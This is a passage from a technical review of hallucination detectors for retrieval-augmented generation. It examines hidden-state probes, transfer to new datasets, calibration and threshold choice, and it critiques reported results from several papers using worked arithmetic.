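The sample may also differ. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as news and question answering, and 153 of its 500 items (31%) belong to the smaller class, which is close to the error rate for those two tasks across RAGTruth. If the sample has no data-to-text responses, their detectors could not gain from the task shortcut that raises other pooled scores. But Rathmayr's probe scored at least 0.838 within every task, so the lack of this shortcut could explain only a small part of the gap.

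The paper's results table also contradicts the summary's claim that no method beats chance. The table gives 0.78 for a method that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled responses, and 0.39 for another method called PRISM. A score of 0.78 is more than four standard errors above chance for a test set of this size, so either the table or the claim must be wrong.

To find out how much of the gap comes from the labels, someone could train a well-regularized probe on 400 of RAGTruth's original responses, with Llama 3.3 as the observer. Until someone does, Rathmayr's result is the better guide to what activations reveal on this benchmark, because its labels clearly match the responses and its test set is 27 times as large.

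### What the probe's direction represents

Checking for task type, length and wording can rule out particular shortcuts. Another approach is to investigate what the probe has learned by looking at which texts score highest and lowest along its direction.

O'Neill and colleagues tested for shortcuts by running a probe trained on Gemma 2 9B on a million passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. Higher scores meant that the probe rated a passage as less supported. They found no consistent pattern in the highest-scoring passages, but most of the lowest-scoring ones repeated themselves. The passage with the lowest score contained the same forum post about healing spells in a game twice, word for word.

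A good detector should generally give low scores to repeated text, because a sentence that repeats earlier text is supported by it. But a probe that only measured repetition would do the same. Their scores should differ when a response reuses the source's words to say something wrong. In the ultrasound example from RAGTruth, "weeks 20 to 32" comes from the passage, so a repetition detector would probably miss the error.

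O'Neill's probe measures more than word overlap. On the news summaries, its F1 was about 15 points higher than that of a classifier using the share of new words and phrases. On ContraTales, where both endings reuse much the same words, the probe scored 0.75. The overlap classifier scored 0.66, which is no better than flagging every story, since that would give 0.67.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested steering, which means pushing a model along the probe's direction while it writes. They trained a separate probe for Gemma 2 2B and had that model summarise news articles. At the start of each summary, they added the probe's direction, multiplied by a number between −60 and +60, to the hidden state at layer 10. GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained unsupported claims, and a text-matching program looked for repeated phrases.

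| Push along the direction | Summaries with unsupported claims | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| +60 (towards "unsupported") | 0.86 | below 0.05 |
| −60 (towards "supported") | 0.35 | 0.84 |

O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the direction causally affects unsupported claims, but it affects repetition at least as much. A summary that keeps repeating a phrase makes fewer new claims, so the lower error rate could be a side effect of repetition. Steering this way would not give users better summaries. O'Neill and colleagues also don't compare the probe's direction with a random one of the same length, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model so strongly.

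Testing a probe on negated statements can help show whether it relies on a shortcut in its training data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested several probes, including SAPLMA, and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". For example, probes trained on affirmative statements did not work on negated ones.

Suppose a probe has learned only that "hydrogen" and "atomic number 1" go together. It will correctly accept "hydrogen has atomic number 1" and reject "hydrogen has atomic number 34". No test set of affirmative statements can expose this shortcut, because the associated terms appear together in every true statement and in no false one. The negated statement "hydrogen does not have atomic number 1" exposes it, because the probe will accept the statement even though it is false.

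*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly finds that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Detectors did significantly worse on wrong answers that drew on the model's associations with the subject than on those that didn't.

Better training may fix the problem with negation. *Truth is Universal* proposes a classifier meant to overcome it and reports 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements. But Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that probing for a model's beliefs is unlikely to work for conceptual reasons, even if models have beliefs. That part of their argument doesn't apply to checking a response against a source, because the label depends on the two texts and not on what the model believes.

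The negation test is easy to apply to unsupported claims. A team can take supported sentences from its test set and negate them, for example by changing "the restaurant takes reservations" to "the restaurant does not take reservations". Nearly all the words stay the same but the label changes, so the detector's score should rise sharply. The team should also negate some unsupported sentences that contradict the source, because those become supported. Otherwise, a detector could pass by flagging every sentence that contains "not".

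*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a direction that detects errors can also correct them. Seven models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters answered 500 trivia questions from memory. For each model, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between the average hidden states for correct and incorrect answers. They then added or subtracted it just before the model began its answer, at six strengths. The probes detected errors with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, but steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

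Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may only correlate with errors, or changing one layer at one position may be too limited an intervention. A third possible explanation, given the design, is that no direction for "correct" can supply a trivia answer the model never learned. In that case, the best the model could do is decline to answer, which exact-match scoring would count as a failure.

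An exact zero is also suspicious. Roy and colleagues report that the result stayed at zero when they sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token. Random sampling alone should turn a few wrong answers into right ones, so the steering or the scoring may have been faulty.

The steering results are a reason for caution about using one probe for both detection and steering, though they aren't evidence against these probes as detectors. They are also a reason to test responses in which repeating the source's wording is a poor guide to support, such as accurate paraphrases and errors that reuse the source's words.

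### A checklist

These six checks need little or no extra computation by the observer. Each gives a figure to report next to the detector's own score.

1. Flag every response and compute F1. This is the minimum to beat, and it depends on the base rate.

2. Score each response by the error rate of its task in the training data, and compute AUROC. Do the same for the generator and for any other category on record, such as document type or customer. If the detector scores about the same as one of these rules, its pooled score is no evidence that it checks claims.

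3. Rank the responses by length alone. Then compare the detector's scores only among responses of similar length, as Rathmayr and colleagues did, preferably within each task.

4. Train a text-only classifier on the same examples. One version should use the words of the response without the source, and another should use simple comparisons, such as the share of names and numbers that don't appear in the source. If the first version matches the probe, the benchmark doesn't require reading the source. It also helps to pair some supported responses with the wrong source document and run the observer again. Nearly all of them are now unsupported, so a probe whose scores barely change isn't using the source.

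5. Report the score for each task, along with the number of supported and unsupported responses. The counts matter because small groups give noisy scores. ReDeEP's 0.395 on data-to-text, for instance, looks worse than guessing, but with only 27 supported responses it is within the range that chance would produce.

6. Shuffle the *training* labels, refit the classifier and score it on the real test labels. The AUROC should be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher average over several shuffles points to a leak between training and test data. Then shuffle the labels only within each task, which keeps each task's error rate but breaks the link between individual responses and their labels. Whatever score remains above 0.5 shows how much the classifier can gain from task type alone. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the *test* labels instead and left the classifier unchanged. Any set of scores averages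 0.5 under that procedure, including scores that come entirely from a shortcut.

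## Moving the detector to new data

A company that trains a detector on RAGTruth and runs it on its own documents changes several things at once. The responses may come from a different generator, and the task may change, for example from answering questions to summarising reports. The labelling rules may also differ, since some datasets count a harmless added detail as unsupported and others accept it. The sources may be much longer. Changing only the generator seems to have little effect on the detector's performance, at least among RAGTruth's six generators. The other changes can reduce performance far more, though few experiments change only one of them.

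### Near-chance results on new tasks and datasets

Dubanowska and colleagues trained classifiers on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. Llama 2 7B wrote new answers to the SQuAD questions, and Llama 3 70B judged each one against the reference answer. Logistic regression and random forests scored between 0.50 and 0.54, whichever RAGTruth tasks they were trained on. Training on RAGTruth's question answering, the task most like SQuAD, gave only 0.51.

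They also moved classifiers between RAGTruth's own tasks. The table gives the scores for logistic regression.

| Tested on | Trained on question answering | Trained on data-to-text | Trained on summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.572 | 0.560 | 0.528 |
| Data-to-text | 0.514 | 0.556 | 0.511 |
| Summarisation | 0.533 | 0.446 | 0.601 |

With 150 test responses per task, guessing can easily score anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The scores are barely better when the training and test tasks match, so the detector had little performance to lose on a new task. Even these matched scores are lower than the 0.64 to 0.69 that logistic regression reached on single tasks in the main experiment, probably because this table uses the layer that scored best on all tasks together, and a layer can raise its pooled score by telling the tasks apart.

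There is a further problem with these numbers. Dubanowska and colleagues label them AUROC, but for several classifiers they appear to be balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the unsupported responses that the detector flags and the supported ones that it passes. On RAGTruth, for instance, the reported precision and recall imply that the classifier on sparse autoencoder features flagged 193 of 226 unsupported responses and passed 127 of 224 supported ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

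(193/226 + 127/224) / 2 = 0.7105

which is exactly the AUROC in the paper. The figures for logistic regression and random forests show nearly the same match.

Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. In five of six transfers between tasks, the autoencoder classifier flagged every response, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 however well its scores rank the responses. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from a misplaced threshold, which is much easier to fix than a useless ranking.

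The threshold can't explain all of the poor results. The figures for SAPLMA and ReDeEP look like real AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, and on SQuAD they were 0.44 to 0.56 for SAPLMA and 0.52 for ReDeEP. ReDeEP isn't a trained classifier in the usual sense, but its heads, layers and weights still have to be chosen on some dataset. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.622 on the Dolly dataset when tuned on Dolly and 0.501 when tuned on RAGTruth. Transfer in the other direction looks better, since ReDeEP scored 0.723 on RAGTruth when tuned on Dolly and 0.754 when tuned on RAGTruth. But Llama 3 8B's error rates imply that flagging every data-to-text response and nothing else would score about 0.73 on RAGTruth.

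Ridder and Schilling had already found poor transfer in December 2024. They trained small neural networks on the generator's own activations, using either RAGTruth or their HalluRAG dataset, then tested each classifier on the other dataset. The table gives accuracy, with ranges across four kinds of activation.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluRAG | HalluRAG | 60–66% | 67–75% |
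| HalluRAG | RAGTruth | 50–53% | 55–57% |
| RAGTruth | HalluRAG | 50–55% | 58–64% |

The classifiers for Llama were close to guessing on the other dataset. Those for Mistral did somewhat better, but not well enough to use.

A second experiment, which left parts of HalluRAG out of training, gives a clue about the cause. Half of HalluRAG's questions are answerable, meaning that the prompt contains the passage with the answer. The prompts for the other half contain only unrelated passages. Leaving out a prompt template or a passage length made no significant difference, but training only on answerable questions cut accuracy on the full test set to chance. Classifiers for Llama trained and tested on answerable questions were 75% to 78% accurate. If accuracy on that half of the full test set stayed near this level, it must have been around 25% on the other half, much worse than guessing.

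One possible explanation is that a direct, confident answer is usually supported when the passage contains the answer, but unsupported when it doesn't, where the right reply is "I cannot answer". A classifier that learned to label confident answers as supported would be wrong on most unanswerable questions. RAGTruth doesn't separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so a different mix of them could account for part of the failure to transfer between datasets.

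### A matrix that is hard to read

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their DRIFT detector on each of six datasets and tested it on all six, always with Llama 3.3 70B. The first two columns of scores below should match, since both come from training and testing on the same dataset.

| Training dataset | Same dataset, main results | Same dataset, transfer experiment | Other five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
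| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.640 | 0.499–0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.401 | 0.482–0.531, and 0.327 on HaluBench |
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 | 0.595 | 0.480–0.586 |
| Legal questions | 0.53 | 0.478 | 0.464–0.592, and 0.346 on HaluBench |
| RAGTruth | 0.47 | 0.437 | 0.452–0.516, and 0.307 on HaluBench |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.804 | 0.481–0.595 |

They don't agree for any dataset, and the gap for HaluEval is 0.32. The 0.640 is close to the 0.62 that DRIFT scored when the model wrote its own HaluEval answers, so the transfer experiment may have used a different version of the data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not explain the difference.

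Half of the rows also provide little evidence about transfer, because DRIFT fails even when it is tested on the same dataset it was trained on. These are the rows for MedHallu, the legal questions and RAGTruth. The most informative row is the one for HaluBench, where DRIFT scored 0.804 on HaluBench itself and at most 0.595 on the other datasets.

The paper concludes from the matrix that detectors transfer well between datasets of the same format and very poorly between formats. Its example of good transfer is the score of 0.725 from HaluEval to HaluBench. But the paper classifies HaluEval as a dataset of ready-made answers and HaluBench as one of freely written answers, so the example contradicts the rule.

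The three scores near 0.3 are also well below chance. Something that correlated with unsupported answers in the training data apparently correlated with supported ones in HaluBench.

### Where transfer partly works

Rathmayr and colleagues got much better results with probes that had trained only on RAGTruth. They tested all four observers on HaluEval's 30,000 examples.

| Task | AUROC on HaluEval | AUROC on RAGTruth |
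|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837–0.943 | 0.858–0.870 |
| Dialogue | 0.682–0.804 | – |
| Summarisation | 0.643–0.704 | 0.770–0.838 |

RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which probably explains the weaker dialogue scores. It does contain summaries, but the probes still lost 0.10 to 0.17 on HaluEval's summaries, so having the same task in both datasets is not enough for the probes to transfer well.

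On question answering, three of the four probes did better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. Detectors don't normally improve on new data, so HaluEval's invented answers must be easier to detect. The checks for shortcuts showed that many of them can be identified by their wording. The probes weren't trained on HaluEval's labels, so they couldn't learn these wording cues from them, which makes the result more credible than a high score after training on HaluEval. They could still benefit from a shortcut learned on RAGTruth that also works on HaluEval. For example, if the invented answers tend to be longer, a probe that partly measures length would score higher.

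Probes trained on RAGTruth scored 0.84 or more on HaluEval in one experiment but roughly 0.5 on SQuAD in another. The gap is surprising because both tests used short-answer questions, but the experiments differed in pooling, capacity control and number of training generators. The SQuAD errors also occurred naturally, while the HaluEval errors were generated deliberately. A poorly chosen threshold may also have lowered the SQuAD scores. Running the released probes on SQuAD answers would take little effort and help separate these explanations, but nobody has reported doing it.

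O'Neill and colleagues tested a smaller move, between their two sets of news summaries. They trained a probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B using one set, then tested it on the other without adjusting anything. The probe's F1 barely fell in either direction, while the F1 of a classifier using the share of new words and phrases fell from 0.78 to 0.42 when it moved from the first set to the second. Because F1 depends on a threshold, the probe's threshold must have worked on the other set too.

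That is a success, but the articles were nearly all that changed between the two sets. The same model wrote the false sentences in both, following the same instructions. The result shows that the probe had not just memorised one newspaper's topics or style, but leaves open whether it would recognise a different kind of error, such as the contradictions in ContraTales.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested claims made from memory and changed only the prompt. They took trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly and asked them again in four styles: an instruction to be truthful, an imitation of a hesitant user, a story with typing errors about a student who only needs to pass, and text resembling ordinary requests. The model got some of these questions wrong in each style, but the overlap in errors between two styles was only 29% to 47%. Even so, a linear support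 vector machine trained on one style and tested on another came within 5% of one trained on the test style.

Activations can therefore carry a signal that persists when the prompt is reworded. But the questions all came from one dataset and were labelled by the same rule. If each prompt style had its own random split, some questions would appear in training under one style and in testing under another, which would make the transfer look better than it is.

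### How a longer source can mislead a classifier

Singh and colleagues give the most detailed account of detectors failing on new data. They cut every training source to 1,200 characters, then tested the detectors on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten fact-checking datasets whose sources average about 3,000 characters. Balanced accuracy across the seven observers was 0.671 to 0.699, which is 5.1 to 7.9 points below the 0.750 scored by MiniCheck, the specialised verifier.

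A better threshold would probably not close that gap, because the problem was how the detectors ranked the claims. Their AUROC on this collection was 0.733 to 0.768. If the scores of supported and unsupported claims both follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.768 allows a balanced accuracy of at most 0.70, which the best detector already had.

Singh and colleagues then checked each measurement separately and found that six to nine, depending on the observer, had reversed direction. A measurement that was higher for supported text in the original test set was higher for unsupported text in the new one. A classifier with fixed weights cannot adjust to this change. If it learned to lower its score when the response and the source share many words, it will keep doing so even after shared words become a sign of unsupported text.

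Shared words are a good example because the arithmetic is simple. The measure is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose two responses each have 20 distinct words, and the supported one shares 18 of them with the source while the unsupported one shares 12.

| Source of the supported response | Source of the unsupported response | Overlap if supported | Overlap if unsupported |
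|---|---|---|---|
| 100 distinct words | 100 distinct words | 18/102 = 0.18 | 12/108 = 0.11 |
| 250 distinct words | 250 distinct words | 18/252 = 0.07 | 12/258 = 0.05 |
| 400 distinct words | 150 distinct words | 18/402 = 0.04 | 12/158 = 0.08 |

A classifier trained on the first row might flag any response with an overlap below 0.14. In the second row it would flag both responses, although the supported one still has the higher overlap. The supported response has the lower overlap only in the third row, where it happens to have the longer source.

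Longer sources alone don't explain why overlap reverses. Singh and colleagues attribute the reversal to overlap naturally dropping when the source is three times longer, whatever the response says, but a drop that affects all responses equally leaves their order unchanged. A reversal needs something more, such as a link between source length and the label, or a different kind of claim. LLM-AggreFact differs from the training data in its tasks and labelling as well as its length, so the experiment can't show that length was responsible. Comparing claims with sources of similar length would be a simple test.

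They also say that the number of reversed measurements "directly predicts" how well an observer does on the new data. Across the seven observers, the correlation between the two is about −0.55, and a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in five. Qwen2.5 7B tied for the most reversals, with nine, but had the second-best balanced accuracy.

To fix this, they propose retraining with sources of up to 2,000 characters and adding two more fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC. They expect this to reduce the gap to between one and three points, but they had not tested it, and 2,000 characters is still well short of 3,000. Hidden-state probes have not been tested on very long sources either. The longest input in Rathmayr's RAGTruth test set is about two thirds of the 4,096-token limit, or roughly 2,700 tokens.

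### Removing what belongs to the question

The largest improvement from any remedy comes from work on question answering. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, suspected that detectors fail in a new field partly because the answer's hidden state also encodes what the question is about. They take the hidden state at the question's last token, *h*_Q, and at the answer's last token, *h*_A, and subtract the part of the answer that points in the question's direction:

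*v* = *h*_A − [(*h*_A · *h*_Q) / |*h*_Q|²] *h*_Q

If *h*_Q is (1, 1) and *h*_A is (3, 1), the fraction is 4/2 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (1, 1) from *h*_A leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to *h*_Q. The method does this at several layers, keeps the dimensions that best separate right from wrong answers in training, and passes them to a small neural network.

Yao and colleagues trained on a mixture of three general question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions) and tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table compares this with training directly on BioASQ.

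| Generator | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | Subtraction, trained on BioASQ | Subtraction, trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.746 | 0.722 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.775 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.784 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.775 |

SAPLMA's score fell by 0.17 to 0.26 when it was moved to the new field, while the new method's score fell by about 0.02. The tradeoff is a slightly lower score when labels from the target field are available.

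The subtraction accounts for only part of the gain. With Qwen3 14B, applying the same selection of layers and dimensions to the ordinary answer state raised AUROC from SAPLMA's 0.55 to 0.66, and subtracting the question raised it to 0.77. With the 30B model, AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.72 and then to 0.78. Giving the classifier both the question and the answer, with no subtraction, reached 0.76 on the larger model. These figures all come from a single random seed, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 means little.

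In one control, a classifier that saw only the *question* scored 0.71 and 0.73. It had no information about the answer, so it must have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong. That helps when a model answers from memory. It doesn't help when the method is used to check claims against a source, because a supported and an unsupported response to the same question would get the same score.

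Yao and colleagues also read the generator's own activations, and they leave the use of a separate model to future work. An observer could do the same subtraction on a finished answer. A summary may have no question to subtract, so someone would have to choose something else. Subtracting the source is risky because the detector is meant to measure agreement with the source.

### Training the observer on correct text

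O'Neill and colleagues adapted the observer, not the features, by training it further on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings. This raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.89 with Gemma 2 9B. With refitted probes, F1 also rose by 0.10 with GPT-2 and by 0.17 with Gemma 2 2B.

They describe this as adaptation without new labels. The extra training used only correct text, although someone has to know that the text is correct. But they fitted the probe on labelled ContraTales examples both before and after that training. The experiment therefore shows that adapted activations are easier to classify once labels for the target dataset are available. It doesn't show that adaptation would make a probe trained on another dataset work.

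Test data may also have leaked into the observer's training. ContraTales has 2,000 examples, and if half of them are correct, the observer's 1,000 training texts were all of the correct ones. O'Neill and colleagues tested the probe on a fold it had not seen, but the observer could already have been trained on that fold's correct endings. The probe might then have detected which endings the observer had seen before. Repeating the experiment with separate stories for the observer's training would settle this. Until then, the gain of 0.14 is best treated as an upper estimate.

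### Broader training data and steadier features

Two results suggest that training on a mix of datasets is not enough by itself to make a detector work on new data. In the BioASQ experiment, SAPLMA was trained on three question sets and still scored only 0.55 to 0.64. Singh's detectors, trained on five datasets, did better, with 0.73 to 0.77 on LLM-AggreFact, but they also use a ready-made verifier's score. Ridder and Schilling suggest merging RAGTruth with HalluRAG, but they did not try it.

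Training on a mixture of datasets can also lower accuracy on familiar data. For all seven of Singh's observers, the classifier trained only on RAGTruth scored 0.013 to 0.023 higher in AUROC on RAGTruth than the one trained on all five datasets, even though the mixed classifier was trained on the same RAGTruth examples and about 40,000 others. Singh and colleagues do not report how the RAGTruth-only classifier did on LLM-AggreFact, so their results don't show how much mixing helps on unfamiliar data.

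Another approach is to keep only measurements whose direction is stable. Singh and colleagues list six that kept the same direction with every observer, including the weighted attention to the source and the variation in source attention across the answer. They attribute this stability to measuring the observer's internal state, but that can't explain all six, because one is the external verifier's score. More importantly, they identified the stable measurements by looking at the new data and did not retrain a classifier on those alone. A fair test would choose the measurements using some datasets and evaluate them on another.

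Attention features have some independent support. Chuang and colleagues' lookback ratios kept an AUROC of 0.853 when moved from answers to summaries, and lookback ratios also carried over to some extent between O'Neill's news datasets. But they failed on ContraTales even with training labels from that dataset, so features that carry over to new data may still miss some kinds of error.

### A few labels from the target

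Labelling some of the new data is the most dependable option, although the evidence for it is mostly indirect. None of these studies took a trained detector, added a small number of labels from the new data and measured the improvement. The indirect evidence is that detectors consistently do better when trained on data like the test data, and that simple classifiers can learn something useful from a few hundred examples.

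A team can also use labels from the new data to diagnose what went wrong. The detector may just need a new threshold if it still ranks responses well and only its verdicts are wrong, but the team has to refit the classifier if the ranking has collapsed. With 50 supported and 50 unsupported responses, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06. That is small enough to detect a reversed ranking with an AUROC of 0.35, but too large to decide between two detectors at 0.75 and 0.78.

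To refit the classifier, a team can compare the original with one trained only on the new labels and one trained on both datasets with extra weight on the new examples. It should choose between them by applying the earlier fitting procedure to the new labels. The original data may not help, because if the two datasets were labeled using different definitions of "unsupported", thousands of old examples can outweigh a few hundred new ones and teach the classifier the wrong rule.

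## Setting the threshold and running the detector

Even a detector that ranks responses well needs a good threshold for deciding which ones to flag. A threshold that works on a benchmark may not suit the responses a company receives, usually because the base rate of unsupported claims is different.

### The same detector at two base rates

Suppose a detector catches 80% of unsupported responses and wrongly flags 15% of supported ones. The table shows the results for 2,000 responses at two base rates.

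| | 35% unsupported | 10% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported responses | 700 | 200 |
| Caught | 560 | 160 |
| Supported responses | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 195 | 270 |
| Precision | 560/755 = 74% | 160/430 = 37% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The detector's AUROC is the same in both columns, but at the lower base rate most of its alarms are false.

Rathmayr and colleagues found this pattern with their 14B observer. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 was 0.763 on the whole RAGTruth test set, where 34.9% of responses are unsupported. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, of which 9.3% and 10.2% are unsupported, it was about 0.40. F1 fell more than in the example, partly because the probe also ranks these responses less well (AUROC of 0.811 and 0.824, against 0.894 overall). An F1 of 0.40 is still more than twice what flagging every response would give at these rates (0.17 to 0.19).

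Raising the threshold restores precision but lowers recall. If the scores of supported and unsupported responses follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of about 0.91. To return to 74% precision at a 10% base rate, the threshold would have to be so high that the detector caught only 38% of the unsupported responses.

A high base rate, by contrast, can make a weak detector look precise. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes a detector for wrong answers given from memory, with an AUROC of only 0.69. At one threshold it catches 57% of wrong answers and flags 30% of correct ones, yet its precision is 85% because three quarters of the answers are wrong. If only 10% of the answers were wrong, the same detector would have a precision of about 18%.

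### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the responses scoring near 0.7 are unsupported. To measure this, researchers sort the responses into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of unsupported responses. If the responses in a bin average 0.75 and 60% of them are unsupported, the gap is 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of responses in each bin.

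A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good calibration. *HalluScan* (2026) compared six detection methods, and the best calibrated one ranked fourth in AUROC. Its calibration error was 0.083 after a correction to its scores. The method that ranked third in AUROC had a calibration error of 0.368 and gave 74% of responses a score of at least 0.9, whether or not they contained an error.

Rathmayr's probes had calibration errors of 0.073 to 0.088 on the pooled test set, but up to 0.121 on single tasks. One likely cause is a training setting that gives the supported and unsupported groups equal total weight. The resulting scores are probabilities for a setting where half of all responses are unsupported. If the base rate is π, a simple correction is

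corrected odds = score / (1 − score) × π / (1 − π)

At a 10% base rate, a score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1 × 1/9, or a 10% probability that the response is unsupported. At a score of 0.9, the response is equally likely to be supported or unsupported. The correction assumes that only the mix of supported and unsupported responses has changed. If a new generator also makes subtler errors, the team needs new labels to recalibrate.

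The same arithmetic helps explain why a threshold of 0.5 worked well on the pooled test set, where its F1 was within 0.006 of the best possible. When probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 equals half the maximum F1, which is about 0.38 here. A raw score of 0.5 corresponds to a corrected probability of 0.35, which is close to 0.38 by coincidence.

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression are two common ways to recalibrate a detector. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. Isotonic regression uses labelled data to fit a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Singh and colleagues apply temperature scaling, then isotonic regression. The first step is almost redundant, since isotonic regression depends on the order of the scores and temperature scaling doesn't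 change it. They fit the isotonic regression separately for different kinds of data, because scores on RAGTruth and HaluEval were distributed too differently to share one curve.

Singh and colleagues attribute their disappointing F1 scores to calibration. All seven of their detectors had an AUROC at least 0.08 higher than ReDeEP's, but only one had a higher F1 (0.717 against 0.713). Calibration may be part of the reason, but the F1 scores also come from data with different base rates. ReDeEP's figure is for Llama 2 7B's responses, half of which are unsupported, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67. In Singh's test data the rate is about 45%, and flagging everything would give 0.62.

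Calibration also can't make a weak detector strong. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies detectors that monitor a response token by token. Temperature scaling did not change their detection power, and isotonic regression improved it by only 12%. Even when allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens, the detectors caught only about 30% of the places where an error began.

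### Choosing a threshold from local labels

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to raise a false alarm. With calibrated probabilities, it makes sense to flag a response when its probability is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 1/10 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 1/2 if the two are equally bad. A team that can't judge how bad either error is may find it easier to set the threshold so that the detector flags as many responses per day as its reviewers can read.

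The team needs labels from its own system to find out how many errors the threshold catches. If 10% of responses are unsupported, a random sample of 300 contains only about 30 unsupported ones. If the detector catches 24 of them, recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in each direction. The same sample has about 270 supported responses, enough to estimate a 15% false-alarm rate to within about 4 points. When unsupported responses are rare, a team can therefore control false alarms with far fewer labels than it needs to measure recall.

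A team can get more unsupported examples without labelling thousands of responses by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring ones, then weighting the results to match the real mix of responses. It still has to label some low-scoring responses, because those contain the errors the detector misses. The team should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and measure its performance on another. Tasks with very different base rates may need separate thresholds.

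### InterpDetect against larger models

Base rates and thresholds also make it hard to compare detectors by F1 alone. In *InterpDetect*, Tan and colleagues compared their small classifier with prompted language models and three ready-made checking tools that used GPT-4.1 (RAGAS, TruLens and RefChecker). The table gives precision (P), recall (R) and F1 for whole responses.

| Detector | Qwen3-0.6b's answers: P | R | F1 | GPT-4.1 mini's answers: P | R | F1 |
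|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Qwen3-0.6b's activations | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.747 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-0.6b, prompted | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.315 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.770 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.809 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.844 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.769 |
| RAGAS | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.777 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.762 |
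| TruLens | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.673 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.650 |
| RefChecker | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.759 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.206 |

The classifier nearly matches GPT-5 on GPT-4.1 mini's answers, which is impressive for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. But an F1 of 0.75 is hard to interpret without the score for flagging every answer, which is about 0.67 when half of the answers are unsupported. Tan and colleagues do not give the size of either test set after filtering, but their recall percentages are consistent with 128 unsupported answers from Qwen and 83 from GPT-4.1 mini.

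For GPT-4.1 mini, TruLens flagged 163 answers, of which 80 were unsupported. The other 83 were supported, so at most 50% of the answers in the set are unsupported, and flagging every answer would score at most 0.67. The classifier scores at least 0.08 higher than flagging every answer would.

We can be certain only that at least 65 of Qwen's answers were supported, because the classifier wrongly flagged that many. If there were exactly 65, flagging every answer would score an F1 of 0.80 and beat the classifier. There were probably more, because Tan and colleagues set TruLens's threshold to maximise F1 and its best score was 0.673. If flagging everything had scored higher, they would probably have found a threshold that did so.

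Similar F1 scores can also come from very different decisions. On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, GPT-5 missed 28 unsupported answers and raised 5 false alarms, while the classifier missed 5 and raised 46. If the set has exactly 83 supported answers, the classifier wrongly flagged 55% of them and GPT-5 flagged 6%. If 10% of answers were unsupported, the classifier's precision at those rates would be 16% and GPT-5's would be 55%. The classifier's precision would be higher if the set has more than 83 supported answers. Tan and colleagues argue that high recall is preferable because a later step can check the flagged answers. That is reasonable if the later step can handle that many flagged answers.

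The comparison isn't entirely even. Tan and colleagues apparently chose the thresholds for RAGAS and TruLens on the test answers, which favours those tools. For RefChecker, they counted an answer as unsupported only if it contradicted the source, so baseless additions passed, which may partly explain its recall of 0.12. The test labels favour the classifier because they came from the same automatic pipeline as its training labels.

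### Detectors that read only the text

LettuceDetect and MiniCheck are the closest alternatives to an observer probe because they also work on a finished response from any generator. LettuceDetect's larger version has 396 million parameters, about an eighth the size of Rathmayr's smallest observer. The AUROC for each RAGTruth task shows which tasks account for the 14B probe's better overall ranking.

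| Task | LettuceDetect-large | 14B probe |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 0.897 | 0.880 |
| Question answering | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Summarisation | 0.746 | 0.838 |

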